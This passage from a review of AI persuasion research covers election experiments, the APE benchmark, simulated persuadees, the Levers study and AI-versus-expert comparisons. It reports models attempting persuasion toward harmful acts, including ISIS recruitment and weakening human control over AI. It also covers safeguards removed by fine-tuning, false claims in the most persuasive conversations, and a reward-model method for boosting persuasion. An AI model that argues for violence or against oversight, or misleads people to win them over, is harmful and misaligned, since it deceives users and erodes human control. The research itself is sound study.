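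The two sides also differed in accuracy, which the researchers had not planned. Most of the fact-checked claims were accurate, but in all three countries the models that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. Rand thinks that the models reproduce a pattern in their training data, since studies have found more inaccuracy in right-leaning content online. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, the political communication scholars Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai point out that this happened even though the models had explicit instructions to remain truthful.

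Participants could not easily protect themselves either, because arguments with evidence persuaded people whether or not the evidence was true. Chance therefore determined both which candidate people heard about and how much misinformation they received. An ethics board that approves a two-sided design would do well to ask for a separate fact-check of each side, using trial conversations, before anyone takes part.

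### Why weakly held opinions move more

Anthropic picked unfamiliar issues partly because it expected opinions on them to be more malleable. A simple model of opinion shows why this is plausible. Suppose that people's rating is the average of all the arguments they have heard, each worth between 0 (fully against) and 100 (fully in favour). Two people both stand at 40, but one has heard 4 arguments about the subject and the other 38. Each now hears two new arguments worth 100:

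- after 4 earlier arguments, the new average is (4 × 40 + 2 × 100) / 6 = 60, a shift of 20 points
- after 38 earlier arguments, it is (38 × 40 + 2 × 100) / 40 = 43, a shift of 3 points

The same conversation looks almost seven times as persuasive with the first person, although the two people started from the same rating. If researchers pick topics that participants have hardly thought about, because those topics are safe, they will tend to get large effects. They would be wrong to expect similar effects on abortion or party loyalty.

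The results of the election studies fit this explanation. Almost all Americans must have had a settled view of Donald Trump by 2024, and the American participants changed their views less than the Canadians and Poles did. But the candidates and political systems also differed, so the comparison is weak evidence.

Research on conspiracy theories seems to contradict the idea that strong views are harder to change. Costello and colleagues found that even deeply entrenched believers shifted their views, and Boissin's team found that conspiracy beliefs were easier to change than other doubtful beliefs. Costello and colleagues suggest that many believers are fairly reasonable people who have never heard a clear alternative explanation. If so, the AI's rebuttals are new to them and may carry more weight than another repetition of the many arguments they already know. People's confidence may then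 matter less than how many of the persuader's arguments they have already heard. Researchers could ask about both before the conversation and report the effect separately for people with strong and weak views.

Experiments on safe topics don't always exaggerate the danger of AI persuasion, because a propagandist can also choose a topic people know little about, such as a new disease or a candidate nobody had heard of a month earlier. An experiment on space ethics may be a better guide to that kind of campaign than one on Trump and Harris.

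### Testing whether models will try

No ethics board would let a model try to talk participants into joining a terrorist group. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) therefore measured whether the model makes the attempt, which needs no participants. They call their benchmark the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE).

APE has 600 topics, 100 in each of six categories. The categories are harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, indisputably harmful subjects such as mass murder and torture, and "undermining control", in which the model argues for weakening human control over AI. A system prompt instructs the model under test to persuade a user of a statement. The user is simulated by a second language model, which plays a person who disagrees and whose starting belief in the statement is between 0 and 20 out of 100. A third model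 classifies each message as an attempt to persuade or not, and a separate check identifies refusals. The score does not depend on whether the simulated user's belief changes.

All the models in the main comparison argued for the harmless statements every time. In the first round of conversation about the harmful statements, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet almost always refused, while Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade the user in around 30% of cases. In one of these cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade a user to join ISIS, despite the user's moral objections.

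GPT-4o attempted persuasion on 59 of the 100 harmful topics. When the researchers asked it to help carry out the same acts, it refused every time. Its safety training apparently covered taking part in violence much better than persuading someone else to commit it. The researchers also fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o to remove its safeguards, and this version almost never refused.

Since a language model does the scoring, Kowal and colleagues compared its labels with the majority view of three human annotators. The two matched on 84% of messages overall and on 77% of those about harmful topics, after leaving out plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. GPT-4o's attempt rate on harmful topics ranged from 56% to 74% when other models were used as judge and as simulated user. A difference of a few points between two models therefore means little, but the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is far too large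 for the choice of judge to explain. The benchmark only counts attempts because the judge could not grade their strength. On a 100-step scale, it was right about 2% of the time, which is close to guessing.

Such results go out of date quickly. The research organisation FAR.AI, where several of the team work, informed the developers of the findings, and its update *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports far fewer attempts to persuade by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The improvement did not last at every company. In February 2026, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues) found that recent GPT and Claude models hardly ever complied on extreme topics, whereas Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request.

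APE estimates how often a model will argue for violence when someone openly tells it to, but not whether those arguments would convince anyone. The persuasive effect measured in a policy experiment may not carry over, because a model that moves people 10 points on content moderation may not move most of them towards terrorism at all. But one success in ten thousand conversations could be enough for a recruiter, and an average shift on a 100-point scale would not reveal it.

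### Replacing participants with simulated ones

Researchers can also try to estimate success by having a language model play the persuadee and report its belief before and after the conversation. This puts no human participants at risk, and thousands of conversations cost little. The method is only useful if the simulated persuadee reacts as a person would. In an early test in 2024, Anthropic found that models' persuasiveness scores did not correlate well with human judgements. It suspected that models favour their own arguments or agree too readily with whatever they read.

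Moore and colleagues compared simulated and human persuadees in more detail by asking for a new rating after each of the persuader's messages. Their human participants fell into two groups of similar size. Ratings in one group barely changed, while ratings in the other changed a lot early on and then drifted partly back. A study that collected only a first and a last rating would miss this pattern, and a simulated persuadee could match the average change without reproducing it.

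The team then built a persuadee that keeps its beliefs outside the language model, in a Bayesian network. This is a set of linked probabilities, in which the belief that short videos reduce attention span can, for instance, raise the belief that social media make people stupid. For every message from the persuader, the program goes through the same steps:

1. A language model splits the message into separate arguments and notes which beliefs each one bears on.
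2. Each argument pushes those beliefs up or down a little. The size of the push depends on how relevant the argument is and on whether this persuadee responds more to logic, emotion or authority.
3. The language model writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs.

Another language model read 50 conversations of each kind and rated from 0 to 100 how human the persuadee seemed. Real participants scored 80.0 and the Bayesian persuadee 81.3. A language model with ordinary instructions to play the persuadee scored 64.7, and showing it the network without the updating steps did not raise the score (64.2), so the explicit updating seems to matter. But a high score means only that a language model found the behaviour lifelike, which is weaker evidence than correctly predicting how much particular people will change their views.

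The choice of simulated persuadee also affected which of the leading models ranked as most persuasive, so a developer who relied on the wrong simulation could identify the wrong model as dangerous. Worse, the team could check its simulated persuadees against people only because it used topics on which it was allowed to persuade people. No such human data exist for terrorist recruitment, and a simulation that reacts realistically to arguments about social media may react unrealistically to arguments for joining a terrorist group.

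## Instructing and training the AI persuader

A persuasion experiment tests one model with particular instructions, training and limits on what it may write. Any of these can change the result considerably, even when the product's name stays the same. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, one from August 2024 and one from March 2025, which are probably the same size. The older version moved British participants 8.6 points on a 100-point scale, and the newer one moved them 11.8. A claim about GPT-4o's persuasiveness therefore means little without the version, the full instructions and any additional training.

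### Three studies, 19 models and 707 issues

Hackenburg's team varied these choices separately in three studies with 76,977 British adults, which *Science* published in December 2025. Study 1 had 29,560 participants and 13 models of very different sizes. Study 2 had 27,605 participants and tested ways of training models to persuade. Study 3 had 19,812 participants and tested the more successful kind of training on leading commercial models of the time, including GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3.

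Sessions followed the usual order, except that participants also explained their view in writing before the chat. They could stop after two turns without losing their fee, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes. The control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers drew up 707 political positions for the models to argue, balanced between left-leaning and right-leaning, so that no single easy topic could dominate the results. Some came from YouGov's polling topics, and GPT-4o wrote others.

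The researchers randomly assigned which model each participant talked to, which of eight strategies the model used, and whether it received personal information about the participant. This let them estimate the effect of each choice separately. Most of the baselines in the table come from the accepted manuscript by Hackenburg and colleagues.

| Change to the persuader | Gain in points | Effect without the change |
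|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in initial training (predicted) | +1.6 | 10.6 |
| Reward model picks the replies, open models | +2.3 | 7.3 |
| Reward model picks the replies, commercial models | +0.6 | 9.8 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | 8.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | +0.4 | 8.5 |

### Model size

The researchers measured size by the computation used in a model's initial training on text. Companies differ in how they then train their models to hold conversations and refuse some requests. To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave the same conversational training to open models, which anyone can download and alter. Among these models, the persuasive effect rose by 1.8 points for every tenfold increase in computation. The largest had received about 5,000 times as much as the smallest, so the trend implies a difference of nearly 7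 points between them.

Commercial models showed no reliable trend between size and persuasiveness. Grok-3 was probably the largest, but it moved people by only 9.1 points, less than the newer GPT-4o. The two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, more than the 1.6-point gain predicted from ten times more computation. It seems that what developers do after the initial training can easily matter more than size. But the sizes of commercial models are outsiders' estimates, and the prediction extends a trend beyond any models that had been tested.

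### Training a model to persuade

In study 2, the researchers tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. The examples were about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from study 1. The gain was only 0.3 points and not statistically significant.

A reward model worked better. This is a second model that scores the persuader's replies. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far the participant's opinion would move. Each new reply then took three steps:

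1. The persuader drafted at least 12 possible replies.
2. The reward model predicted how persuasive each one would be.
3. The participant saw only the reply with the highest score.

This procedure only selects among the persuader's drafts, without training the persuader itself. Even so, it raised a small Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less, perhaps because their drafts were so similar that the reward model had little to choose from.

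The small Llama model can run on a laptop, so restricting access to the largest models would not be enough to keep persuasive AI from people who would misuse it. But copying the method also requires a capable reward model and tens of thousands of conversations with measured changes of opinion, which makes such data sensitive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) withheld most of their transcripts, partly because others could use them to train persuaders.

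In an October 2026 study, Dalmiere and colleagues got a different result for fine-tuning. They trained a small Llama model first on conspiracy websites and then on the arguments from Anthropic's 2024 persuasion study. Finally, they used preference optimisation, showing the model pairs of arguments for the same claim and training it to favour the one that had persuaded its reader more.

Fine-tuning on Anthropic's arguments increased the average change of opinion by 73% compared with conspiracy training alone, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimisation had no detectable additional effect, possibly because its training pairs came from the same collection of arguments and so gave the model little new to learn.

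The two fine-tuning results may be compatible. Hackenburg's team started with models that could already hold a persuasive conversation, while Dalmiere's team started with one that had just learned to write like a conspiracy website. The second model probably had more to learn from examples of ordinary arguments. Dalmiere's team didn't test whether the second stage would work without the conspiracy training. They also used fixed texts instead of conversations and did not preregister the study.

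Their two findings for GPT-4 are hard to reconcile. On average, its texts changed opinions no more than neutral texts did. But in a supplementary analysis, the team reports that GPT-4's texts did better than neutral ones among people with low, medium and high initial agreement.

### Telling the model how to persuade

The eight strategies in the Levers study came from research on political persuasion. One instruction to the model was to present many facts and a lot of evidence. Others were to tell stories, to show that similar people agreed, or to connect the position to the participant's moral values, which researchers call moral reframing. In deep canvassing, the model first asked about the participant's views at length. The simplest instruction was to be as persuasive as possible.

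The instruction to use facts was the most effective, at 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the simplest instruction. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the simplest instruction. This shows only that these models did not use the two strategies well in short text chats, not that the strategies are poor in general. Deep canvassing began as a technique for volunteers on doorsteps, and in a nine-minute chat, listening leaves less time for arguments.

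### What the model knows about the participant

Hackenburg and colleagues tested several ways of tailoring an AI's arguments to each person, a form of persuasion that many people fear. Tailoring increased persuasion by 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point. In study 1, they added the participant's first rating and written explanation to the model's instructions. In the later studies, they also used details such as age, education and party affiliation when training the models or choosing replies.

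This comparison measures the value of information that the model has before the conversation starts. Even without it, the model can read and respond to what the participant writes, so the experiment doesn't show that adapting to a person is useless. The researchers supplied only ordinary personal and political details. Information about someone's debts or loneliness might help the model more, though an ethics board would have good reason to object to such a test.

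*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined the same issue with a game. The persuader tried to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing some facts and withholding others. Sometimes the persuader could see what the target knew and wanted, and sometimes it had to find out by asking.

The first target was a computer program that responded only to relevant facts. OpenAI's o3 succeeded in 65% of games when it could see the target's knowledge and preferences, but in only 6% when it had to ask about them. Human persuaders succeeded in 22% of games when they could see this information and 29% when they had to ask. The researchers then replaced the program with people who role-played assigned preferences. Against them, o3 succeeded in 51% of games when it had to ask, and it did not do significantly better when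 it could see the information.

Real people may respond to rhetoric that has no effect on a rational program, or volunteer information that the program would not. Either could explain how o3 persuaded them without working out what they knew and wanted. However, the researchers excluded 182 of 413 games because the target had not followed the assigned preferences at the start. This left only 78 games with o3, too few to rule out a moderate benefit from information about what the target knew and wanted.

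### Persuasiveness and accuracy

The Levers study also checked whether the models' claims were accurate. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and a version with web search rated the accuracy of each from 0 to 100. On a sample of messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50, which the study counted as accurate.

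Several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The reward model lowered the accuracy of open models by about 2 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning raised it by about 5 points but hardly made the models more persuasive. The instruction to "use facts and evidence" led the most persuasive models to make more false claims, though an ethics board might assume it is the safest of the eight.

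To estimate how persuasive an AI model could be under the most favourable conditions, the researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations with the most promising combinations of model, instruction, training and personal information. These conversations shifted people's views by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. Among people who initially disagreed, the effect was 26.5 points. The models made about 22 claims per conversation, and almost 30% of them were inaccurate.

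False claims may have made the models more persuasive, or they may be a by-product of making many claims quickly. The researchers found some evidence that they are a by-product in study 2, where one Llama model was no more persuasive when told to use made-up information than when given the usual instruction to use facts. But this was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. In Anthropic's 2024 study, the prompt that allowed made-up information produced the most persuasive arguments.

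### Does the number of claims explain persuasion?

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the most effective changes worked largely because they led models to make more factual claims. They call the number of checkable claims in a conversation its information density. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasive effect. The researchers estimate that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions.

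The same instruction can produce very different numbers of claims per message in different models. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a newer model, given the same persuasion prompt and 60 of the same positions as the Levers study (*Science*, 2025), made 2.0 claims per message, compared with 0.7 in the earlier study. The newer model is the most obvious reason for the difference, but the two studies were not a controlled comparison.

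At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims can't explain the whole gain from the reward model. It led open models to make about 1.15 more claims per conversation, which should have added about 0.35 points, but they gained 2.3. An extra claim may add more when there are few others, or the reward model may also have picked replies that were better in other ways.

The 2026 comparison with expert humans seems to give stronger support. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues plotted the average number of claims against the persuasive effect for 13 conditions, some with human persuaders and some with AI. The number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation between conditions (R² = 0.89), while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. If participants were persuaded mainly because they learned true facts, accurate claims should have predicted the effect at least as well.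 The gap suggests that false claims persuade too, although with 13 data points it could partly be due to chance.

A close correlation across 13 conditions doesn't prove that making more claims causes more persuasion, because the conditions also differed in other ways. The AI wrote 294 words per reply and the elite debaters wrote 54, and a longer reply has room for more explanation and more answers to objections, as well as more claims. If people are actually persuaded by answers to their objections, and persuaders who answer them well also tend to cite many facts, the same correlation could appear even though telling a persuader to add facts would achieve nothing. The researchers did find that claims predicted persuasion better than word counts did, but they can adjust only for differences they have measured.

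The researchers also slowed the AI down and shortened its replies to match the debaters. Its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it became only as persuasive as debaters who had received coaching. This fits the explanation that the AI was more persuasive because it made more claims, but the speed and length of its replies changed too. The coached debaters were also just as persuasive with far fewer claims (about 4.6 per conversation, judging from the reported increase after coaching), so the number of claims can't be the whole explanation.

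Even if claims do cause persuasion, they could do so in several ways. Each claim might persuade a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. People might also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing each one. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate these possibilities with their data.

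Researchers can test the explanation more directly by randomly assigning what the model may say. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) did this in two experiments with 2,193 Americans who believed conspiracy theories. The model reduced those beliefs substantially less when the researchers told it to persuade without evidence, counterarguments or reasoning. Telling it to inform instead of persuade, or to be as brief as possible, did not weaken the effect much, even though the brevity instruction roughly halved the length of its replies.

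Evidence and reasoning therefore seem to matter a lot, at least for conspiracy beliefs, but longer replies are not always better. A short reply may keep only the strongest points. However, the researchers chose group sizes to detect a halving of the effect, so they could have missed a smaller loss from brevity. The instruction that barred facts also barred reasoning, so the experiment can't show how much the facts contributed by themselves.

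### Limiting how much the model writes

Researchers who want to control length can't rely on a word limit in the instructions, because models follow such limits only loosely. In the 2026 comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave each model a new target every day, using the formula

ℓ = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

Here E is the average message length the researchers want, M is the model's average so far, p is the share of the planned sample they have collected, and ℓ is the next target length. Suppose they want 50 words per message, but after 40% of the sample the model has averaged 65. The new target is (50 − 0.4 × 65) / 0.6 = 40 words. If the model then keeps to 40, its overall average will be 50.

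This controls only the average message length. In the example, early participants get much longer messages than late ones, so researchers should check that the two groups don't differ in other ways.

### When the model doesn't argue for its side

A model may also fail to follow its main instruction, which is to argue for the assigned position. It may refuse, give a balanced overview or abandon the position when the participant argues against it. Model compliance is the extent to which the model argues as instructed.

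In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human and AI persuaders argued for assigned claims, some of them false. The AI persuaders failed to argue for their side in 3.5% of conversations and the humans in 9.1%. The AI's rate was 5.4% for false claims and 1.5% for true ones. Only about a third of the failures were open concessions. In the rest, the persuader had never properly taken up its position, so researchers who look only for concessions will miss most failures. When researchers compare humans with AI, the AI may do better partly because it carries out the task more consistently.

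Researchers then have to decide what to do with the failed conversations. Suppose a model tries to persuade 100 participants of a false claim, while opinions in the control group don't change. Eighty participants are open to persuasion, and the other 20 are sceptics who object until the model switches to arguing against the claim.

| Participants | Number | Change if the model always argued its side | Actual change |
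|---|---|---|---|
| Open to persuasion | 80 | +10 | +10 |
| Sceptics | 20 | +2 | −5 |
| Average | 100 | +8.4 | +7 |

If the researchers analyse everyone as assigned, they get an effect of 7 points. This is the effect of giving this model this instruction, including the times when it fails to follow it. If they keep only the 80 compliant conversations, they get 10 points, which is too high an estimate of the effect of the model's arguments, because a fully compliant model would have achieved only 8.4. Leaving out the failed conversations removes the sceptics from the treatment group but not from the control group, so the two groups are no longer comparable.

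Researchers should therefore report the analysis of all participants as assigned as the main result, together with how often the model complied for each topic and side. If a model refuses more often on one side of an issue, even a two-sided design can push the sample's average opinion in one direction. Researchers also need the compliance rate to interpret a small effect, which may mean that the model is a poor persuader or that it often refused to try. If it often refused, the result is reassuring only as long as the model's safeguards hold. Researchers have to test a version that complies to find out how persuasive the model would be without those safeguards, but the training that removes refusals may also change how well it argues.

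## Comparing the AI with neutral conversations and human persuaders

A persuasive effect is a difference between two groups, so its size depends on the comparison group as much as on the persuader. Suppose that ratings rise by 10 points after a chat with an AI, by 6 after a chat with a human persuader, by 2 after a neutral chat, and by 1 among people who rate the statement twice with no chat. Researchers could truthfully report that the AI had an effect of 4 points compared with the human persuader, 8 compared with the neutral chat, or 9 compared with no chat.

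### What each comparison group reveals

The simplest comparison group has no conversation. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used one in a quiz with two possible answers per question. Some participants took the quiz alone, while others chatted with a persuader who steered them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. The solo group gave the researchers a baseline for judging whether a persuader had made participants' answers better or worse.

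When the subject is a matter of opinion, an active control is more useful, because it also matches the time and effort of the persuasive chat. In the experiments by Moore and colleagues, a participant in the control group might rate the claim that social media are making people stupid, but chat about whether dogs are better than cats. A chat about pets doesn't make anyone think about social media, though, so the measured effect includes any change that ten minutes of thinking about the subject would have caused. People who have just heard one side of an argument can also easily guess what the researchers hope to see, while the chat about pets gives no hint of it. To separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of thinking about the subject, researchers could add a group whose chat partner asks about social media without taking a side.

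Researchers can also give everyone in one group the same fixed text. They can check it for errors beforehand and match its length to that of a text by another author. This is a fair test of written arguments, but the author can't answer a reader's objections. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* raises the possibility that larger models have persuasive abilities that a 200-word text is too short to show.

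Comparing an AI with human persuaders shows whether replacing people with AI would make a campaign more effective. The choice of control group doesn't affect this comparison, because a different control group would change both effects by the same amount. For example, if an AI moves people 12.9 points more than a neutral chat does, and a human moves them 8.3 points more, the AI leads by 4.6 points with any control group. Researchers still need a control group to find out whether either persuader changed anyone's mind.

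Participants in both groups should also be told the same thing about their partner, or the comparison will mix the persuader's skill with the effect of the label. Liu and colleagues told quiz takers that their partner could be "another human participant or an AI" and that its input might not be helpful. This is a reasonable compromise because it warns participants that their partner may be a machine and may mislead them, but gives them no reason to treat human and AI partners differently.

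### Which humans the AI is compared with

"More persuasive than humans" can mean more persuasive than a champion debater who has researched the subject for weeks, or than a panel member who saw the topic a minute ago and earns the same small fee whether or not they persuade anyone.

Liu and colleagues warn that unmotivated human participants can make an AI look more persuasive than it is, so they paid their human persuaders extra when quiz takers chose the answer the persuader was arguing for. Quiz takers still followed Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 67.5% of questions, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders. The bonus makes it less likely that the humans did worse because they didn't care. But the human persuaders came from Prolific, like the quiz takers, and nobody had selected them for skill.

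Pay is only one of the conditions that affect how well human persuaders do. They may also do badly if they have no time to research the subject, disagree with the position they have to defend, or aren't used to arguing by text. Readers need to know these conditions to judge whether an AI did better because it was very persuasive or because the people it competed against were at a disadvantage.

### Rough parity in earlier studies

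Research on persuasive machines is older than ChatGPT. *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023) combined 121 experiments with a total of 53,977 participants. The AI communicators included virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors. Overall, they were as persuasive as humans, but worse at changing what people intended to do.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found only seven suitable studies, with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons between a model and humans. The average difference in persuasiveness was a negligible 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09).

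The studies behind this average disagree a lot, and the researchers attribute about three quarters of the variation in results to real differences between the studies. They recorded the model, format, subject and outcome of each comparison, but their list of features doesn't include the human persuaders' skill or pay. The average therefore treats human persuaders as one group, although they may have differed greatly from study to study.

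Comparisons from 2021 and 2022 tended to favour humans, and later ones moved the average difference to about zero. Better models may not explain all of this change, because Hölbling and colleagues point out that the later studies also let the models hold conversations, while the earlier ones used fixed texts. When they analysed model, format and subject together, models did 0.49 standard deviations worse against humans in fixed texts than in conversations. That analysis estimated six numbers from 12 comparisons, so the exact figure is unreliable.

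### GPT-4 in ten-minute debates

One of the seven studies, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, became particularly well known. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) randomly paired 900 Americans with either GPT-4 or another participant. Each pair debated one of 30 questions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, with sides assigned at random. The debaters had four minutes for an opening statement, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

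In half of the conditions, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Debating GPT-4 with this information increased the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2% (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%) compared with debating a human without it. When GPT-4 lacked the information, the increase was 21.9% and not statistically significant. Humans who received the information were no more persuasive than those who didn't, but they had to read and use it under time pressure.

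The figure of 81.2% doesn't mean that GPT-4 persuaded 81% of people, or 81% more people than humans did. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose that 40% of people who debated a human ended up agreeing with their opponent:

- their odds of agreeing are 40/60 = 0.67
- an increase of 81.2% gives odds of 0.67 × 1.812 = 1.21
- odds of 1.21 correspond to a share of 1.21/2.21 = 55%

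The share that agrees rises by 15 percentage points in this example. If only 10% had agreed after debating a human, the share would rise to about 17%.

Salvi and colleagues also report that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than humans "64.4% of the time". This is the same result in another form, since 1.812/(1 + 1.812) = 0.644. Roughly speaking, suppose one person debated this version of GPT-4 and a similar person debated a human. If they ended up agreeing with their opponents to different degrees, the first would agree more in 64.4% of cases. The figure leaves out ties, which are common on a five-point scale. In a simpler analysis, the advantage was 0.36 points on that scale.

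The participants were arguing as well as listening, and in every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, they tended to move towards the side the researchers had told them to defend. Some of GPT-4's advantage may therefore have come from preventing participants from persuading themselves of their assigned position. Without a neutral conversation for comparison, it's hard to say how far GPT-4 would have moved someone who was only listening.

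The human opponents earned about €2.50 for the session, got no bonus for winning and often had to defend a view they didn't hold. Salvi and colleagues checked whether defending an unshared view explained the result by including only opponents who already agreed with their assigned side. GPT-4 with personal data still had a significant advantage, although the smaller sample made its size very uncertain (6% to 367%).

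In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error in the paper's direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without personal data. The p-value was 0.07, not 0.04, so the difference was not statistically significant. Many readers had concluded that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive, as the original text suggested. The estimated gain in odds is still large, at 48.7%, but the data are compatible with anything from a small loss to more than a doubling. The much larger Levers study found only a very small benefit from personal information, so a large general benefit now looks unlikely.

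### Political consultants and experienced debaters

Testing the AI against professionals reduces the worry that the human persuaders were weak. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected messages from professional political consultants and had GPT-4 write messages on the same three subjects: vaccine mandates, the claim that US elections are rigged, and the deportation of illegal immigrants. There were messages for and against each. The 4,955 American participants read one message per subject, and the researchers used a control group to estimate how far each kind of message moved people.

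GPT-4's ordinary messages beat the consultants' by 3.0 points out of 100 when arguing for a position and by 2.4 points when arguing against one. Telling GPT-4 to write like a supporter of the reader's party added no significant advantage overall. The table shows that GPT-4's lead came entirely from messages on the political right.

| Position of the message | GPT-4's lead over the consultants, in points |
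|---|---|
| Elections are rigged | 4.1 |
| Deportations are a good solution | 3.4 |
| Vaccine mandates are not a good response | 6.3 |
| The three opposite positions | no significant difference |

GPT-4 may have been unusually good at right-wing messages, or the consultants may have written weaker ones, perhaps because they had less practice with them or disliked them. Either way, "GPT-4 beats political consultants" is too broad a summary. The election claim also shows how much the choice of human persuader matters to an ethics board. If a consultant refuses to write that elections are rigged, or writes it half-heartedly, the AI's lead will partly reflect the consultant's reluctance to mislead people.

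Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *This House Debates AI*, entered Llama 3.1, a large open model from 2024, in 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Llama won 51.2% of its debates, as judged by independent raters, and came 6th among the 21 debaters on average score. Raters found it clearer and more confident than the humans but no more convincing. Llama thus matched a much stronger group than Salvi's, although the raters were judging a contest between two sides, whereas participants in most persuasion experiments hear only one.

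### Frontier models against paid experts

Hackenburg and colleagues designed their 2026 comparison to give the human persuaders every reasonable advantage. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on three 0–100 items and then entered a text chat. Software assigned them to an AI persuader, a human persuader who was online at the same time, or a non-political chat with GPT-4o. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. A typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes and six turns. The AI persuaders came from four companies and included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

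The first group of persuaders in Study 1 was 132 ordinary panel members. To find a more talented second group, the researchers had already run a four-round tournament in which 1,154 panel members competed over 9,475 conversations. They invited roughly the best tenth to Study 1, and 87 took part. The third group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters voted on which policy positions everyone would argue, so they could choose the ones that suited them. Study 3 later added 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers.

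| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect compared with neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | £12 | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | £24 | 4 days' notice, 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 21 days' notice, about 8 paid hours of research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

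The best random laypeople could earn only an extra £10. The other groups competed for prizes of £250 to £1,000, and the selected laypeople and debaters could also earn a bonus of up to about £15 per conversation, depending on how close their persuasive effect came to the AI's. The debaters' bonus averaged £8.50 per conversation, so they had good reason to try hard until the end.

Skill and motivation helped. The tournament winners were 2.5 points more persuasive than random laypeople, which shows that the tournament had selected for more than luck. A study that used only random laypeople would have reported a lead of 8.2 points for the AI, almost twice its lead over the debaters. The canvassers had the highest pay and the most experience, but they did no better than the selected laypeople. Perhaps much of what they had learned in conversation was of little use in a text chat. They also had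 no practice sessions on the platform.

The table gives the AI's lead over each group, using the AI's average over all three studies. In Study 1 alone, the AI led the debaters by 6.0 points instead of 4.6. The AI therefore seems to have done somewhat worse in Study 3, where its lead over the canvassers may have been smaller than 5.9 points. Hackenburg and colleagues report no meaningful differences between the studies, so a smaller lead would hardly change the conclusion.

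Because an average can hide a few very persuasive people, the researchers also estimated an effect for each persuader in Studies 1 and 2. The highest estimate for a human was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for the AI. These estimates are cautious because the researchers adjusted each person's result towards the average of their group. Without this adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's, but chance alone should have produced about 16 if all the humans had been as persuasive as the AI.

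The AI also led on all ten policy positions, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of human persuaders.

### Coaching the debaters

Study 2 tested whether the debaters could learn from the AI that had outperformed them. Forty-three came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI, read its instructions and look through their own earlier conversations, which now showed how much each participant's opinion had changed. They could also ask what the AI would have written in their place at any point in those conversations. They then argued the same positions again for the same bonuses.

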